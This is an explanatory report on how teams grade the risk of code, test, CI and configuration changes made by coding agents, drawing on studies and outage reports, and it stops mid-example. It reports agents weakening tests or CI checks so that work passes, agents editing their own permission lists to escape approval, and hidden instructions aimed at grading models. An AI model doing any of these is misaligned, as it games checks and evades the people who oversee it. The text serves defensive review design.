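The same edit would be correct if the company had decided to make accounts public. Tests have to change when requirements do, so a reviewer can't tell from the file alone whether an edit is right. Whether the edit strengthens or weakens the tests is more informative. Adding a test rarely does harm, but deleting, skipping or loosening one lowers the standard for all later work.

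An agent told to make a failing pipeline pass can repair the code or weaken the check, and the pipeline passes either way. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* warns that some agents weaken the check. It advises reviewers to look at CI and test settings before application code, and to require an explicit justification for removed tests, lower coverage thresholds (the minimum share of code that tests must exercise) or new conditions on when a step runs.

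Another useful safeguard is to run the old tests on the new code. If an old test fails, the change has altered the behaviour it checks, and a person can decide whether anyone asked for that. This takes far less effort than reading every edited test.

An ownership file, named `CODEOWNERS` on GitHub, lists who should review changes to particular folders. Their approval is compulsory only if the repository's settings require it. Deleting the line for the login folder has no immediate effect on users, but later changes to the login check no longer go to the people who understand it. GitHub reads the copy of the file on the branch a change would merge into, so an edit to the file is still subject to the old rules. The file should therefore list an owner for itself.

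Coding agents also read settings from the repository. Instruction files contain directions such as "run the tests before proposing a change". These files are often plain text and look like documentation, but deleting one sentence can change how every agent working there behaves. Other settings list the commands an agent may run without asking. An agent that can edit this list freely can remove its own need for permission, so a person should approve every such edit, however small.

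Platforms can also reduce what an agent gains by editing a protected file. In a roadmap published in March 2026, GitHub describes rules that let an organisation choose who may start workflows, and includes its own agent, Copilot, among the examples. GitHub also plans to tie each secret to particular workflows, so that "Modified or unexpected workflows won't receive credentials". An agent could then still propose any edit to the publishing workflow, but the edited version would not receive the publishing token.

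Workflows that call a language model need similar limits. GitHub's review guide treats it as a blocker if a workflow inserts text from strangers into a prompt without cleaning it, or runs the model's output as a command without validating it. The Nx title check had much the same flaw, although it didn't use a model.

### How often agents edit CI files, and how those changes fare

Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, examined 711,923 file changes by five coding agents in 1,605 public GitHub repositories. Only 3.25% involved YAML, the format most CI services use for configuration. Ghaleb identified CI services' files by patterns in their names and found 7,817 changes to them, about 1.1% of the total.

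The share of pull requests is larger, because a single CI file is enough to alter the pipeline. Of the 33,580 pull requests in the merge comparison, 2,383, or about 7%, edited CI configuration. Ghaleb compared how often maintainers merged the two groups, and how often their pipelines succeeded across 99,930 workflow runs:

| Agent | Merged, with CI edits | Merged, without | Runs succeeded, with CI edits | Runs succeeded, without |
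|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 61.0% | 58.9% | 78.4% | 72.4% |
| Copilot | 58.7% | 40.9% | 74.8% | 68.8% |
| Cursor | 60.0% | 65.7% | 83.1% | 79.1% |
| Devin | 63.4% | 52.5% | 83.2% | 81.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 77.0% | 82.9% | 64.0% | 64.1% |
| All | 67.8% | 71.8% | 75.6% | 74.9% |

Overall, changes with CI edits had a merge rate 4 points lower than changes without them, but for three of the five agents the rate was higher with CI edits. Part of the overall gap probably comes from the mix of agents, since Codex had the highest merge rates and edited YAML files least often. The overall difference in successful runs could easily be due to chance.

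Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their regular code and suggests that most may not need extra scrutiny, but the evidence doesn't support that. Removing a failing check raises the success rate, so a successful run is weaker evidence of reliability when the change edits the pipeline. Merged changes can also be unsafe, as Nx's flawed title check was. The study has no human comparison group and did not measure incidents or security faults.

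### Changes that mix application code with deployment files

Soualhi and Suleiman studied 26,999 pull requests to see whether people inspect such changes. The pull requests were opened in June and July 2025 and merged by the end of August, all in repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). They came from two datasets, AIDev and MOSAIC-3M, and only MOSAIC-3M included human authors.

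The researchers used file paths to find changes that edited both application code and deployment files, meaning CI configuration, container settings, infrastructure code or automation scripts. These mixed changes made up about 4.5% of agents' merged changes in both collections and 3.3% of people's. More than 70% of the agents' mixed changes included CI configuration.

They then paired each mixed change with one that edited only application code. For agents, both changes in a pair came from the same agent. The changes in every pair also matched on language, part of the program and whether tests changed, and had similar numbers of application files. A merge was "silent" if no person other than the author commented on or reviewed the change.

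| Authors | Matched pairs | Silent merges, application code only | Silent merges, mixed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, MOSAIC-3M | 79 | 21.5% | 19.0% |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M | 80 | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| Agents, AIDev | 687 | 47.2% | 43.1% |

The fairest comparison is within MOSAIC-3M, where 56.2% of agents' mixed changes merged silently, compared with 19.0% of people's. That is a large gap even with so few pairs. The effect of adding deployment files is less clear. Silent merges were less common with them in AIDev and more common in MOSAIC-3M, where the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Maintainers evidently did not consistently look harder at an agent's work when it included deployment files.

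The silent mixed changes took a median of about half an hour to merge. Soualhi and Suleiman say these changes bypassed human inspection, which is probably too strong, because a developer may ask an agent for a change, read the result and merge it without writing anything. That merge would also be recorded as silent.

To test whether maintainers were simply merging their own agents' work, the researchers looked separately at 2,232 changes of all kinds from authors with no write access. People other than the author reviewed 63.6% of the agents' changes and 82.7% of the humans'. After adjusting for size and other factors, the odds of review were 63.7% lower for agents' changes, a figure that sounds larger than the 19-point gap in review rates. The gap suggests that repository ownership doesn't fully explain why agents' changes are reviewed less often. Agents and habits have changed since mid-2025,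 so the exact rates may no longer hold.

Passing automated checks is weak evidence for a silent merge that edits CI configuration, because the edit may have changed those checks. Soualhi and Suleiman recommend turning off automatic merging for changes that touch workflow or infrastructure folders, and requiring approval from someone other than the author. That would cover the files that control the most and add little review work, since mixed changes are so rare. It would miss changes that edit only tests or lockfiles, which the study groups with documentation as maintenance. That category would include both a README correction and the deletion of a security test. It made up 17.7% of agents' merged changes in MOSAIC-3M and 25.4% in AIDev.

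## Are configuration and content files safe to change freely?

Files that aren't program code, such as text, data tables and settings, can get the lowest risk grade if only people read them. Content that a program parses and acts on needs a higher grade, because a bad value can crash the program just as a bad line of code can.

People often misjudge which changes are safe. *SENTRY* (2026), a paper on change approval at financial institutions, reports that many major incidents came from changes assessed as low risk. The assessments relied on a questionnaire filled in by the person requesting the change, who may not know which other applications depend on what is being changed.

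### Four files that look alike

| File | What reads it | What a bad edit can do |
|---|---|---|
| `help/refunds.md` | Customers | Mislead readers until someone corrects it |
| `prompts/support.md` | A language model that answers customers | Change what the chatbot tells every customer |
| `data/prices.csv` | The checkout program | Charge the wrong amount on every order, or crash on a blank cell |
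| `config/flags.json` | Every running copy of the application | Switch on unfinished code for everyone |

The first two files are both plain text and might contain the same sentence about refunds. If someone changes "30 days" to "90 days" in the help page, some customers will ask for refunds they can't have. If someone makes the same edit to the prompt, a chatbot that can issue refunds may start granting those requests.

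The last file holds feature flags, which are settings that turn parts of a program on or off without a new release. Changing `false` to `true` is a one-word edit, but it can cause code written over months to run for the first time. The risk depends on the code the flag controls, which doesn't appear in the change.

Settings can also control access. *Safeguarding Dynamic Configuration Changes at Scale* (Qiu, Teng and colleagues) describes how Airbnb changes the behaviour of running services without restarting them. Its examples include a new address form, a longer or shorter timeout and a stricter authorization rule. A team that reviews every edit to its login code could still let an equivalent change to a setting through without review.

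Faults in prompts can be hard to notice because the model still produces fluent answers. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about its coding agent to three changes, one of which was an instruction to be less verbose. The instruction made the agent's code worse, but several weeks of internal testing had shown no problem. As paddo points out, trying a change on 5% of users for six hours achieves little if the only symptom is complaints three weeks later.

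### Three outages that began with data or settings

In each of these outages, new data triggered a hidden fault in code that had been running without trouble. None of the three operators reported an AI error.

CrowdStrike's Falcon security sensor runs partly inside the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. The company updates the sensor's code in numbered versions and sends out new detection rules separately, in what it calls channel files. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the July 2024 outage to a sensor version released that February, which introduced a type of rule with 21 fields but supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed the mismatch because every rule and test accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never looked for the missing value.

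On July 19, CrowdStrike released a rule that did require a particular value in the 21st field. The program that validates channel files approved the rule because its checks were also written for 21 values. The sensor then read past the end of its list of values, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) shows that the company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then the file had sent more than 8 million Windows systems into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Withdrawing it protected computers that had not yet received it, but it took ten days to get about 99% of sensors back online.

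CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It released detection rules without these stages. CrowdStrike accurately describes the faulty file as "configuration data" and not code, but the file could still crash Windows because the program reading it had enough system privilege to do so.

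A program called Service Control checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorized and within its quota. According to Google's report on its June 2025 incident, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers added new quota checks to the program on May 29. They released the code region by region, but the faulty part would run only when a policy triggered it. No policy did so during the staged rollout, so the rollout finished without testing that part.

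On June 12, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database, and the system copied it around the world within seconds. The new code tried to use a missing value and had no error handling, so Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and disabled the new checks everywhere within 40. One large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover because the many restarting servers overloaded the database.

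The policy data went everywhere at once instead of in stages, and no feature flag controlled the new code. Google says a flag would have exposed the fault before it reached customers.

**Cloudflare, November 2025.** Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites. One of its tools uses a machine-learning model to predict whether a request comes from a person or a bot. A file lists the traits, or "features", that the model uses. Every five minutes, a program rebuilds this file from a database query and sends it to the whole network.

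On November 18, Cloudflare engineers changed a database's permissions so that users could see details of more tables. The query that built the bot-detection feature file didn't specify a database, so it began returning duplicates (Cloudflare, 2025). The file normally held about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past the traffic software's limit of 200. The newer version of that software did not handle the error and crashed. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so some customers' rules blocked real visitors.

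The permissions change reached the database one part at a time. But any updated part could produce a bad file for the entire network, so the service failed and recovered as good and bad files alternated. Engineers at first suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

Nobody had edited the feature file, so a gate on edits to it would not have stopped any change. The change that needed scrutiny was a permissions update meant to improve security. To grade it correctly, a reviewer would have needed to know that a query relied on the old permissions and that the query's results went to every server.

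### What staged rollout changes

Cloudflare had a similar outage on December 5, 2025, which affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Engineers had again sent a configuration change everywhere at once. New software went first to employees and then to a growing share of customers, but a new setting reached 90% of servers within seconds (Cloudflare, 2026). By May 2026 the company had built a tool that releases settings in stages and reverses them automatically if errors rise. Its servers now also keep the old file if they can't read a new one.

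A fault in February 2026, before that work was complete, shows how a slower spread can limit damage. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a cleanup task that should have deleted only the customer address ranges marked for removal. Because its request was missing a value, the task started deleting all 4,306 ranges. It worked through the list gradually, and an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100. At that pace, it would have taken more than three hours to finish.

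The damage spread slowly enough that three-quarters of the address ranges were unaffected, but this didn't make it easier to repair. Full recovery took just over six hours, partly because the task had also deleted settings attached to some of the ranges.

### How many incidents start with configuration?

Code changes and configuration changes each trigger a large share of incidents. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* gives the clearest published split, though its data is old. Of the thousands of outages it covers from 2010 to 2017, new program releases triggered 37% and configuration releases 31%. In 2025, Meta wrote that code changes cause "the plurality" of its production incidents (the largest share, but not necessarily a majority). It called configuration changes "another large category" and gave no percentages.

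*Linking Software Changes to Incident Reports* (Bunschoten, 2025) attributes 53 of 258 public incident reports from Google to code defects and 44 to configuration errors. Another 56 were too vague to classify. A language model labelled 208 of the reports, so labelling errors could explain the small difference between code and configuration.

Configuration may matter more in the widest outages. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) examined reports that Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud published in 2020 and found that configuration errors were the leading cause, by the widest margin in outages that affected several regions. That would be expected if settings spread faster than code. However, about 46% of the events had no stated cause.

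The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, gives 62% for "configuration/change management" as a cause of major software and system outages, according to GIXtools. This figure is harder to interpret because the category could include a badly managed code release.

Two studies count repairs instead of causes. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that engineers resolved 13.0% of incidents by fixing configuration and 6.3% by restoring an earlier configuration, compared with 8.9% by rolling back a deployment. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026), a study of Wikimedia, found that changes made after an incident were 4.6 times as likely to target server configuration as other changes were. But a configuration edit can fix a problem that configuration didn't cause, as when engineers raise a limit to cope with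 heavy traffic.

All these shares depend on how faults are classified. Each of the three outages above required both a code fault and a change to data or settings, so a researcher could count it under either heading. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a test for AI agents that repair services, counts a wrong setting as a configuration fault even if it is delivered as source code.

The shares of outages also don't show which kind of edit is riskier, because that depends on how many of each a company makes. Suppose 10,000 code releases trigger 37 outages and 40,000 configuration changes trigger 31. A code release is then almost five times as likely to cause an outage. If the same 31 outages came from only 5,000 configuration changes, a configuration change would be riskier than a code release. The evidence is strong enough to reject grading all configuration changes as low risk, but not to rank them as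 riskier than code changes.

### The case for a low grade

Most edits to prose are harmless, and reviewing them takes time away from changes that need review. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large technology company where engineers submit tens of thousands of changes a day. Many are routine, and only a small fraction cause severe incidents.

At the institutions in *SENTRY*, a review takes 10 minutes on average and each change has about four approvers. The help-page edit in the earlier worked example had an expected harm of 0.1 hours, or six minutes, so even one average review would take more time than it could be expected to save.

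There is also a reasonable argument for leniency with settings, since a bad one is often quick to reverse. In February 2026, a configuration change to a safety filter disrupted all the Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI service. Google Cloud (2026) reports that engineers restored the old configuration and added capacity, and the incident ended in just under two hours.

Staged rollout also costs money. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* argues that it makes little sense for smaller companies because building it slows down their product development. That seems right for a company with one service and a few servers, where a bad setting can't spread far.

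Security companies have a further reason to move fast, since attackers change tactics quickly and a day's delay could leave customers exposed. But a canary release can be useful in less than a day. CrowdStrike's rule crashed a computer the next time Windows reported a certain kind of activity, so running it on a small group of machines for a few minutes would probably have revealed the fault.

Automatic checks take even less work. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends watching for empty or truncated data and raising an alert if a configuration is much smaller than the previous version. It also advises keeping the old configuration running until a person approves the suspect data. Cloudflare's file grew, so the check should also flag large increases in size.

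### Grading a file by its readers

To grade a content or configuration file, a team should first ask what reads it, and then how widely and quickly its contents spread. The file's name and format matter much less. One way to combine the answers is this:

| What reads the file | Spreads slowly or to few systems | Reaches many systems within minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Only people | Low | Low, unless wrong advice could cause serious harm |
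| A program that rejects bad input and keeps the old version | Low | Medium |
| A program that trusts its input | Medium | High |

The help page is low risk under this test, while a flag file that every server re-reads each minute without checking is high risk. A price table might be medium risk if it goes out with the next staged release. But validation catches only errors a program can recognize. A blank price is easy to detect, but a price of $4.90 instead of $49 may look valid, so a table that can change what thousands of customers are charged within minutes deserves a high grade even if the program validates it.

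A new program can also start reading an existing file. If a company connects a support chatbot to its help pages, the chatbot reads every page and repeats its contents to customers. The pages then need a new grade, even though nobody has edited them.

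## How do path rules grade a change, and where do they misgrade it?

To use path rules, a team lists once the files and folders it considers dangerous, and a program grades every change against that list without reading the edited lines. Path rules are consistent and take little effort to apply, but they give a spelling correction and a security hole in the same file the same grade.

### The algorithm

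The list is a series of patterns, each with a tier, or risk level. A short one might look like this:

```
*                    medium
docs/                low
*.md                 low
src/auth/            high
db/migrate/          high
.github/workflows/   high
```

The pattern `*` matches every file, `*.md` matches files whose names end in `.md`, and a folder name matches everything inside the folder. A program then grades a change in three steps:

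1. It lists the path of every file in the change.
2. It compares each path with the patterns from top to bottom and gives the file the tier of the last pattern that matches.
3. It gives the whole change the highest tier that any of its files received.

The order of the patterns can change a file's grade. The file `src/auth/notes.md` matches both `*.md` and `src/auth/`, so it is high risk here, but it would be low risk if the `*.md` line came last. The `*.md` line also makes `AGENTS.md` low risk, although that file often holds the instructions that every coding agent in the repository follows. To raise its grade, the team would need to add a separate line for it below `*.md`.

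Using the highest tier prevents harmless files from lowering the grade of a dangerous change. If the program averaged the tiers, an author could lower a migration's grade by correcting a few help pages in the same change. Bates's *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* describes the same principle at the messaging company Customer.io, whose review system uses the riskiest area when a change touches several risk areas.

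### From a match to a required reviewer

Ownership files use the same kind of matching but attach people to each pattern instead of a tier. Google already had a similar rule when GitHub's *Introducing code owners* (2017) announced the feature. At least one owner of every affected part of the folder tree had to approve a change, according to *Software Engineering at Google* (2017). A GitHub ownership file might contain these lines:

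```
*              @acme/developers
/src/auth/     @acme/security
/db/migrate/   @acme/data
```

When someone opens a pull request, GitHub finds the last matching line for each file and asks the owners on that line for a review. If the repository requires an owner's approval, any one owner on the line can give it, GitHub's *About code owners* states. The requirement is off by default, according to *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), a study of human responsibility for agents' work. If it is on and a change touches files that match two different lines, an owner from each line must approve, according to a reply in the forum thread *CODEOWNER Required Reviews*.

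GitLab lets a team divide its CODEOWNERS file into sections, and each matching section requires its own approval. In an example from GitLab's *Advanced CODEOWNERS configuration*, an edit to `model/db/CHANGELOG.txt` needs three approvals because the general approvers own every file, the documentation team owns text files, and the database team owns the `model/db/` folder.

GitLab's file can also set how many approvals a section needs, so a team can require more review for riskier files. In GitHub's file, one owner's approval is enough for each line, but GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a separate feature that can require more. For example, an organisation can require one approval from its data team for every `.sql` file and two from its security team for login code.

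Few public projects use ownership files to separate risky files from safe ones. Lulla, Kula and Treude (2025), in *Automated Code Review Assignments*, found ownership files in only 675 of the 10,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of the 645 valid files, 244 contained only a rule for `*`, which applies equally to a login check and a help page. The next most common pattern, `/.github/`, which covers the workflow folder, appeared in 48 files.

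In the year after projects adopted an ownership file, the number of review actions per pull request barely changed, but the named owners' share of them rose from 20% to 25%. Ownership files seem to redirect attention more than they increase it. That could still be useful if the attention moved to riskier files. Lulla and colleagues could not tell whether it did, because they counted reviews for whole pull requests.

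### One change, five files

Suppose an agent proposes a change to five files, and the team grades it with the six-line list above.

| File | Edit | Tier | What the edit can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `src/auth/login.py` | Corrects the spelling of a comment | High | Nothing, since Python ignores comments |
| `db/migrate/042_nickname.sql` | Adds an optional column | High | Lock a table briefly |
| `package-lock.json` | Updates one package | Medium | Bring in new outside code |
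| `README.md` | Rewords the installation advice | Low | Mislead a reader |
| `src/shared/records.py` | Changes one default value | Medium | Show customers one another's records |

The last edit is in a shared helper, a function that many parts of the program use:

```
- def get_record(record_id, user, check_owner=True):
+ def get_record(record_id, user, check_owner=False):
```

The function fetches a record from the database. Before the edit, it first checked that the record belonged to the person requesting it, unless the calling code turned the check off. After the edit, it runs the check only if the calling code turns it on. If 60 other places in the program rely on the default, all 60 will get records without the ownership check, and none of the files containing those calls appears in the change.

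This edit scores 8 out of 10 on the five-property scale because it affects most records, the exposure can't be undone, and few tests would reveal the fault. The comment cannot affect the program, but the path rule ranks it one tier above the helper edit.

The whole change is graded high risk, so a person will review it. But the ownership file assigns the comment edit to the security team and the helper edit to the general group of developers. The agent might also submit the edits as five separate changes, since small changes are easier to review. The comment edit would then wait for approval, while the helper edit would go through without it if only high-risk changes need approval.

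If the team added `src/shared/` to the high tier, the rule would catch this edit, but it would also hold every harmless edit to a folder that developers probably change often.

### Cloudflare's tiers combine size with sensitive paths

In April 2026, Cloudflare described a system of AI agents that review its engineers' changes. A short function decides how many agents look at each change, and it applies these tests in order:

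| Test | Tier | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 files, or any security-sensitive path | Full | 7 or more |
| At most 10 changed lines and 20 files | Trivial | 2 |
| At most 100 changed lines and 20 files | Lite | 4 |
| Everything else | Full | 7 or more |

Security-sensitive paths include `auth/`, `crypto/` and any path that sounds "even remotely security-related". Under these tests, the comment fix alone would get the full set of agents, including a security specialist. The helper edit removes one line and adds one, so it would count as trivial and get no specialist. A one-line migration that drops a column would probably be trivial too. Cloudflare exempts migrations from a filter that hides generated files, so its agents see them, but the exemption doesn't raise their tier.

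The published function, which Cloudflare says is simplified, checks only each file's new path. If a change edits `auth/check.ts` and moves it to `lib/check.ts`, the function no longer counts the file as sensitive. A path rule should check both the old and new paths of a moved file.

Cloudflare also strips lockfiles from a change "before the agents see any code", but doesn't say whether it does this before or after the function counts lines. Suppose a change consists of 2,000 new lines in a lockfile. If the filter runs first, the function counts no lines and grades the change as trivial. If the function runs first, the change gets a full review from at least seven agents, none of which can see the lockfile. In both cases the tier doesn't reflect the risk of the new packages, so a separate tool has to check them.

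The tiers save money. Full reviews made up 60% of about 131,000 reviews in the first month and cost $1.68 each on average, compared with $0.20 for trivial ones. If every review had cost as much as a full one, the bill would have been about $220,000 instead of $155,000. The saving is probably smaller than that difference, because a short change costs less to review than a long one even when the same number of agents read it.

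### GitLab's proposal combines paths with keywords

GitLab's *MR Risk Assessment for Duo Code Review* starts from a complaint about path rules. Under them, a safe reorganisation of 50 files can get the same review requirements as a three-line edit to critical login code. GitLab proposes that an AI agent should score each change, using what the edit does, where it is and the history of the affected code. "Domain gates" would then set a minimum level for certain subjects:

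| Subject | Examples of what triggers the gate | Minimum level |
|---|---|---|
| Migrations | `db/migrate/`, `.sql` | High |
| Infrastructure and deployment | `*.tf`, `Dockerfile`, `.gitlab-ci.yml` | High |
| Cryptography and secrets | `encrypt`, `vault` | Critical |
| Payments | `stripe`, `billing`, `charge` | Critical |

Other gates cover login and permission code, personal data, and audit records. The final level is the higher of the agent's score and the gate's minimum. The agent can therefore raise the grade of a dangerous edit in an ordinary folder, such as the edit to the helper, but it can't bring the grade below high for the migration that adds a harmless column.

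Keywords can find payment code in a folder called `utils`, which a path pattern would miss. But a program that reports a battery's charge might also count as payment processing, and the keywords GitLab lists would miss the line that loosens the helper's check. No gate covers lockfiles or tests.

At first, GitLab plans to use the risk level only to inform reviewers, so a high level would not block a merge. The assessment would run once, when the author opens the change or marks it ready for review, and would not run again when an agent adds more commits. GitLab had not yet built the part that starts an assessment, according to GitLab's *[FF] `duo_mr_risk_classification`*, the page that tracks the feature's release.

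### Too much review in some folders, too little in others

Requiring review of a harmless edit in a sensitive file wastes the reviewer's time and may also make reviewers less careful. Someone who approves nine spelling corrections in the login folder may not read the tenth change closely. The web-hosting company Vercel used to require human approval for every change to one of its largest repositories, which is equivalent to a path rule that puts every file (`*`) in the top tier. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026), in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, report that people approved over half of these changes without a comment and 18% in under five minutes, though some silent approvals surely followed a careful reading of a sound change.

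The opposite error, a dangerous edit in an ordinary file, is worse because nobody is asked to look for it. Bates describes a background job at Customer.io that was meant to find inactive users. It needed a user's ID, activity count and last active date. The developer passed an existing object containing all three to an outside service that stores every request, but the object also contained the complete user record, including names and email addresses. The tests passed, and a rule for login or payment code would not have flagged a background job. Customer.io's system escalated the change because it traced where the data went.

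Ona, which makes coding agents, lets AI approve changes that meet six criteria. Five exclude sensitive kinds of work, such as migrations, CI configuration and login code, and the sixth requires fewer than 1,000 changed lines (Stark, 2026, *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*). A background job like Customer.io's could meet all six. Ona's reviewing agent can still escalate such a change if it notices the problem, so Ona depends on the agent to catch faults that the criteria do not cover.

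A change can also affect code that depends on the edited file. Suppose the login module uses a shared date function to decide when a session expires. An edit that makes the function return local time instead of universal time could keep some users signed in for hours too long. The fault appears in the login module, but the rule for `src/auth/` doesn't apply because the edit didn't touch any file there. Cloudflare acknowledges a similar limit in its AI reviewers, which can flag a changed interface but can't verify that every program using it has been updated.

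### Lists that go stale

A path rule stops working if someone renames the folder it protects. When `src/auth/` becomes `src/identity/`, the old pattern matches nothing and the login code falls to the default tier, with no error message. A high default would be safer than the medium one in the example. The team could also have CI report any pattern that matches no files, which would catch most renames immediately.

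Lists of owners also go out of date. Lulla and colleagues list ten named owners who were not among their repositories' top 100 contributors. Three of the ten made no commits and opened or reviewed no pull requests from 2022 to 2024. GitHub doesn't assign an owner who no longer exists or has lost access. GitLab automatically approves a rule if none of its owners can be reached, because otherwise nobody could satisfy it. A rule for the most dangerous folder could therefore stay in the file without protecting that folder.

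Large companies have tried to automate the upkeep. *Ownership at Large* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes a Facebook system that uses data mining and machine learning to suggest more suitable owners for millions of files, data tables and settings. A small team can do the upkeep by hand, with a calendar reminder.

### Agents' sweeping edits

Grading a change by its highest-tier file works badly when the change touches many files. If 5% of a repository's files are high risk and a change touches 20 files at random, the chance that it includes at least one high-risk file is 64%. With 50 files, the chance is 92%. The actual chance is usually lower because real changes cluster in related folders, but an agent told to replace an outdated function everywhere edits files in whichever folders use it.

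tianpan.co's *CODEOWNERS for the Fleet* (July 2026) describes what happens next. The agent's change touches 400 directories, matches every pattern and requests reviews from 40 teams. If each approval is compulsory, one slow team can block the whole change, and other people keep editing the same files in the meantime. The essay argues that such a change is one decision applied thousands of times. It proposes that one team should approve the method, check a random sample of the edits and give other teams a deadline to object, except in areas like login and billing.

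Sampling usually catches common errors but often misses rare ones. If 100 of 10,000 edits are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only ten are wrong, the chance is about 26%, and a single bad edit in a permission check may cause an incident.

The argument is also stronger for a conventional program, which makes the same replacement everywhere, than for a language model, which may treat each file differently. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) describes a project to enlarge the ID numbers in Google's advertising code. In most cases an engineer had to undo some of the model's edits because they were wrong or unnecessary. Google then split the work and sent each part to that code's owners. The engineers still estimated that AI halved the time the project took. Adams and colleagues report a similar distinction at Meta,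 which can accept a mechanical conversion wholesale once someone has approved the method, but evaluates AI-generated conversions one change at a time.

### The case for path rules

A path rule needs no record of past incidents, so a team can use it on a project's first day. GitLab lists new projects with no review history as an unsolved problem for its proposal. Path rules also cost almost nothing to run, but the saving over a language model can be small, since Vercel pays only about $51 a week to have one grade its changes.

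Predictability is probably worth more. An author can work out the grade before writing any code, and two changes to the same files always get the same grade. Bates argues that engineers trust Customer.io's system because it is predictable rather than flawless. Path rules are also easy to explain and correct. GitHub shows which line of the ownership file applies to each file, so someone who disagrees with a grade knows which line to edit.

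Most importantly, text inside a change cannot lower the grade that a path rule gives it. A language model that grades changes reads their comments, descriptions and code, any of which may contain instructions aimed at the model. Vercel removes invisible characters that can hide such instructions and never lets the model approve changes from untrusted authors, but Phamous and colleagues concede that no single defence is absolute. Vercel therefore requires a person to review any change to a path that the ownership file protects and any change to 100 or more files, and the model cannot override either requirement.

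An author can still get around a path rule by choosing where to put the code. An agent that can't get an edit to `src/auth/` approved may complete its task by changing a shared helper instead, without intending to avoid review. The edit then gets the helper's grade, even if it gives access to the same records.

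## How can a tool work out what a change does?

Path rules misgrade some edits because they don't take the edited lines into account. Semantic scoring analyzes those lines, using either a mechanical tool or a language model. A mechanical tool parses the code or traces how its parts connect, and gives checkable answers to narrow questions. A language model interprets the code and can answer broader questions, but its mistakes are harder to detect.

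### Comparing syntax trees

A parser turns source code into an abstract syntax tree, which arranges every function, condition and value in a hierarchy and leaves out most spaces and line breaks. If the trees before and after an edit are identical, the edit changed only the layout.

Difftastic, an open-source comparison tool, can run this check without listing every difference. It returns 0 if the two trees match and 1 if they don't. Its Arch Linux manual page, *DIFFT(1)*, lists an option that also ignores comments. With that option, the spelling correction in `src/auth/login.py` from the five-file example leaves the two trees identical, so a gate could let it through.

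When the trees differ, a longer comparison lists how. *A Structural Model for Contextual Code Changes* (2020) describes the usual two steps. The program matches nodes in the old tree with nodes in the new one, then works out which insertions, deletions, updates and moves turn one into the other. The edit to the shared helper comes out as a single update:

```
function get_record
  parameter check_owner
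    default value: True -> False
```

A grader has to compare values as well as the tree's shape. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) counts only changes in shape for one of its measurements, so neither lowering a discount from 0.9 to 0.8 nor the helper edit would count.

Difftastic errs on the side of reporting a change when it can't rule one out. If it can't parse a file, it compares the lines instead, and it treats any reordering as a change. These choices cause some unnecessary reviews but rarely hide an edit.

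Ignoring comments is riskier, because some comments change how tools behave. Squawk, a checker for PostgreSQL migrations, stops warning about a dropped column if the line above it reads `-- squawk-ignore ban-drop-column`. A gate that ignores comments would rate adding that line as harmless. The team should list such comments and treat them as code.

A program's tree can change while its behavior stays the same, as when a developer renames a private variable. But a person can't safely judge from a change's appearance whether it affects behavior. *SemaDiff* (Ayub, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a Java library in which a developer replaced three lines with one neat line. The old code returned a copy of a list, but the new code returned a fixed-size view of the original data, so any caller that tried to add an item would crash.

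To look for such differences, their tool has a language model write a small class that calls the edited code, then write tests for that class. It runs the same tests on the old and new versions and reports a change in behaviour if any result differs. On 183 commits from seven Java projects, it found 53 of the 95 that changed behaviour and raised no false alarms on the other 88. A reported difference is therefore strong evidence that behaviour changed, but finding none is only weak evidence that it stayed the same. The method suits changes that an agent describes as pure cleanup, which should not alter behaviour. It is less useful for new features, which should.

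### Following calls to the code that depends on an edit

Impact analysis looks beyond the edited file. It takes the whole program as input and works in three steps:

1. It records which functions call which others, and which files import which others. The record of calls is known as a call graph.
2. It starts at the edited function and lists everything that calls it.
3. It repeats this for each caller until it finds no new ones.

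The output is a list of code that the edit could affect. For the helper edit, a complete list would include all 60 places that rely on the old default. A team can then run its path rules on this list as well as on the edited files. An edit to a shared date function would get a high risk grade because the login module calls it, even though the edit contains no login code.

Such lists are usually far too long, because most code that an edit can reach still works afterwards. In *Impact Is Not Invalidation*, Anand (2026) tested pytest-testmon, a tool that records which lines each test runs and selects the tests that an edit could affect. Of 604 tests sampled from Python libraries, 151 failed after a commit. The tool selected 131 of these, but also 185 tests that still passed. Anand calculates that in ordinary use, where under 2% of tests fail, fewer than 4% of the tests the tool selects would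 fail. A tool that graded edits by reach alone would hold nearly every edit to a popular helper.

Impact analysis can also miss dependent code, particularly in languages such as Python and JavaScript, where a program can store a function in a variable and call it later. The terminal recorder asciinema does this with its commands:

```
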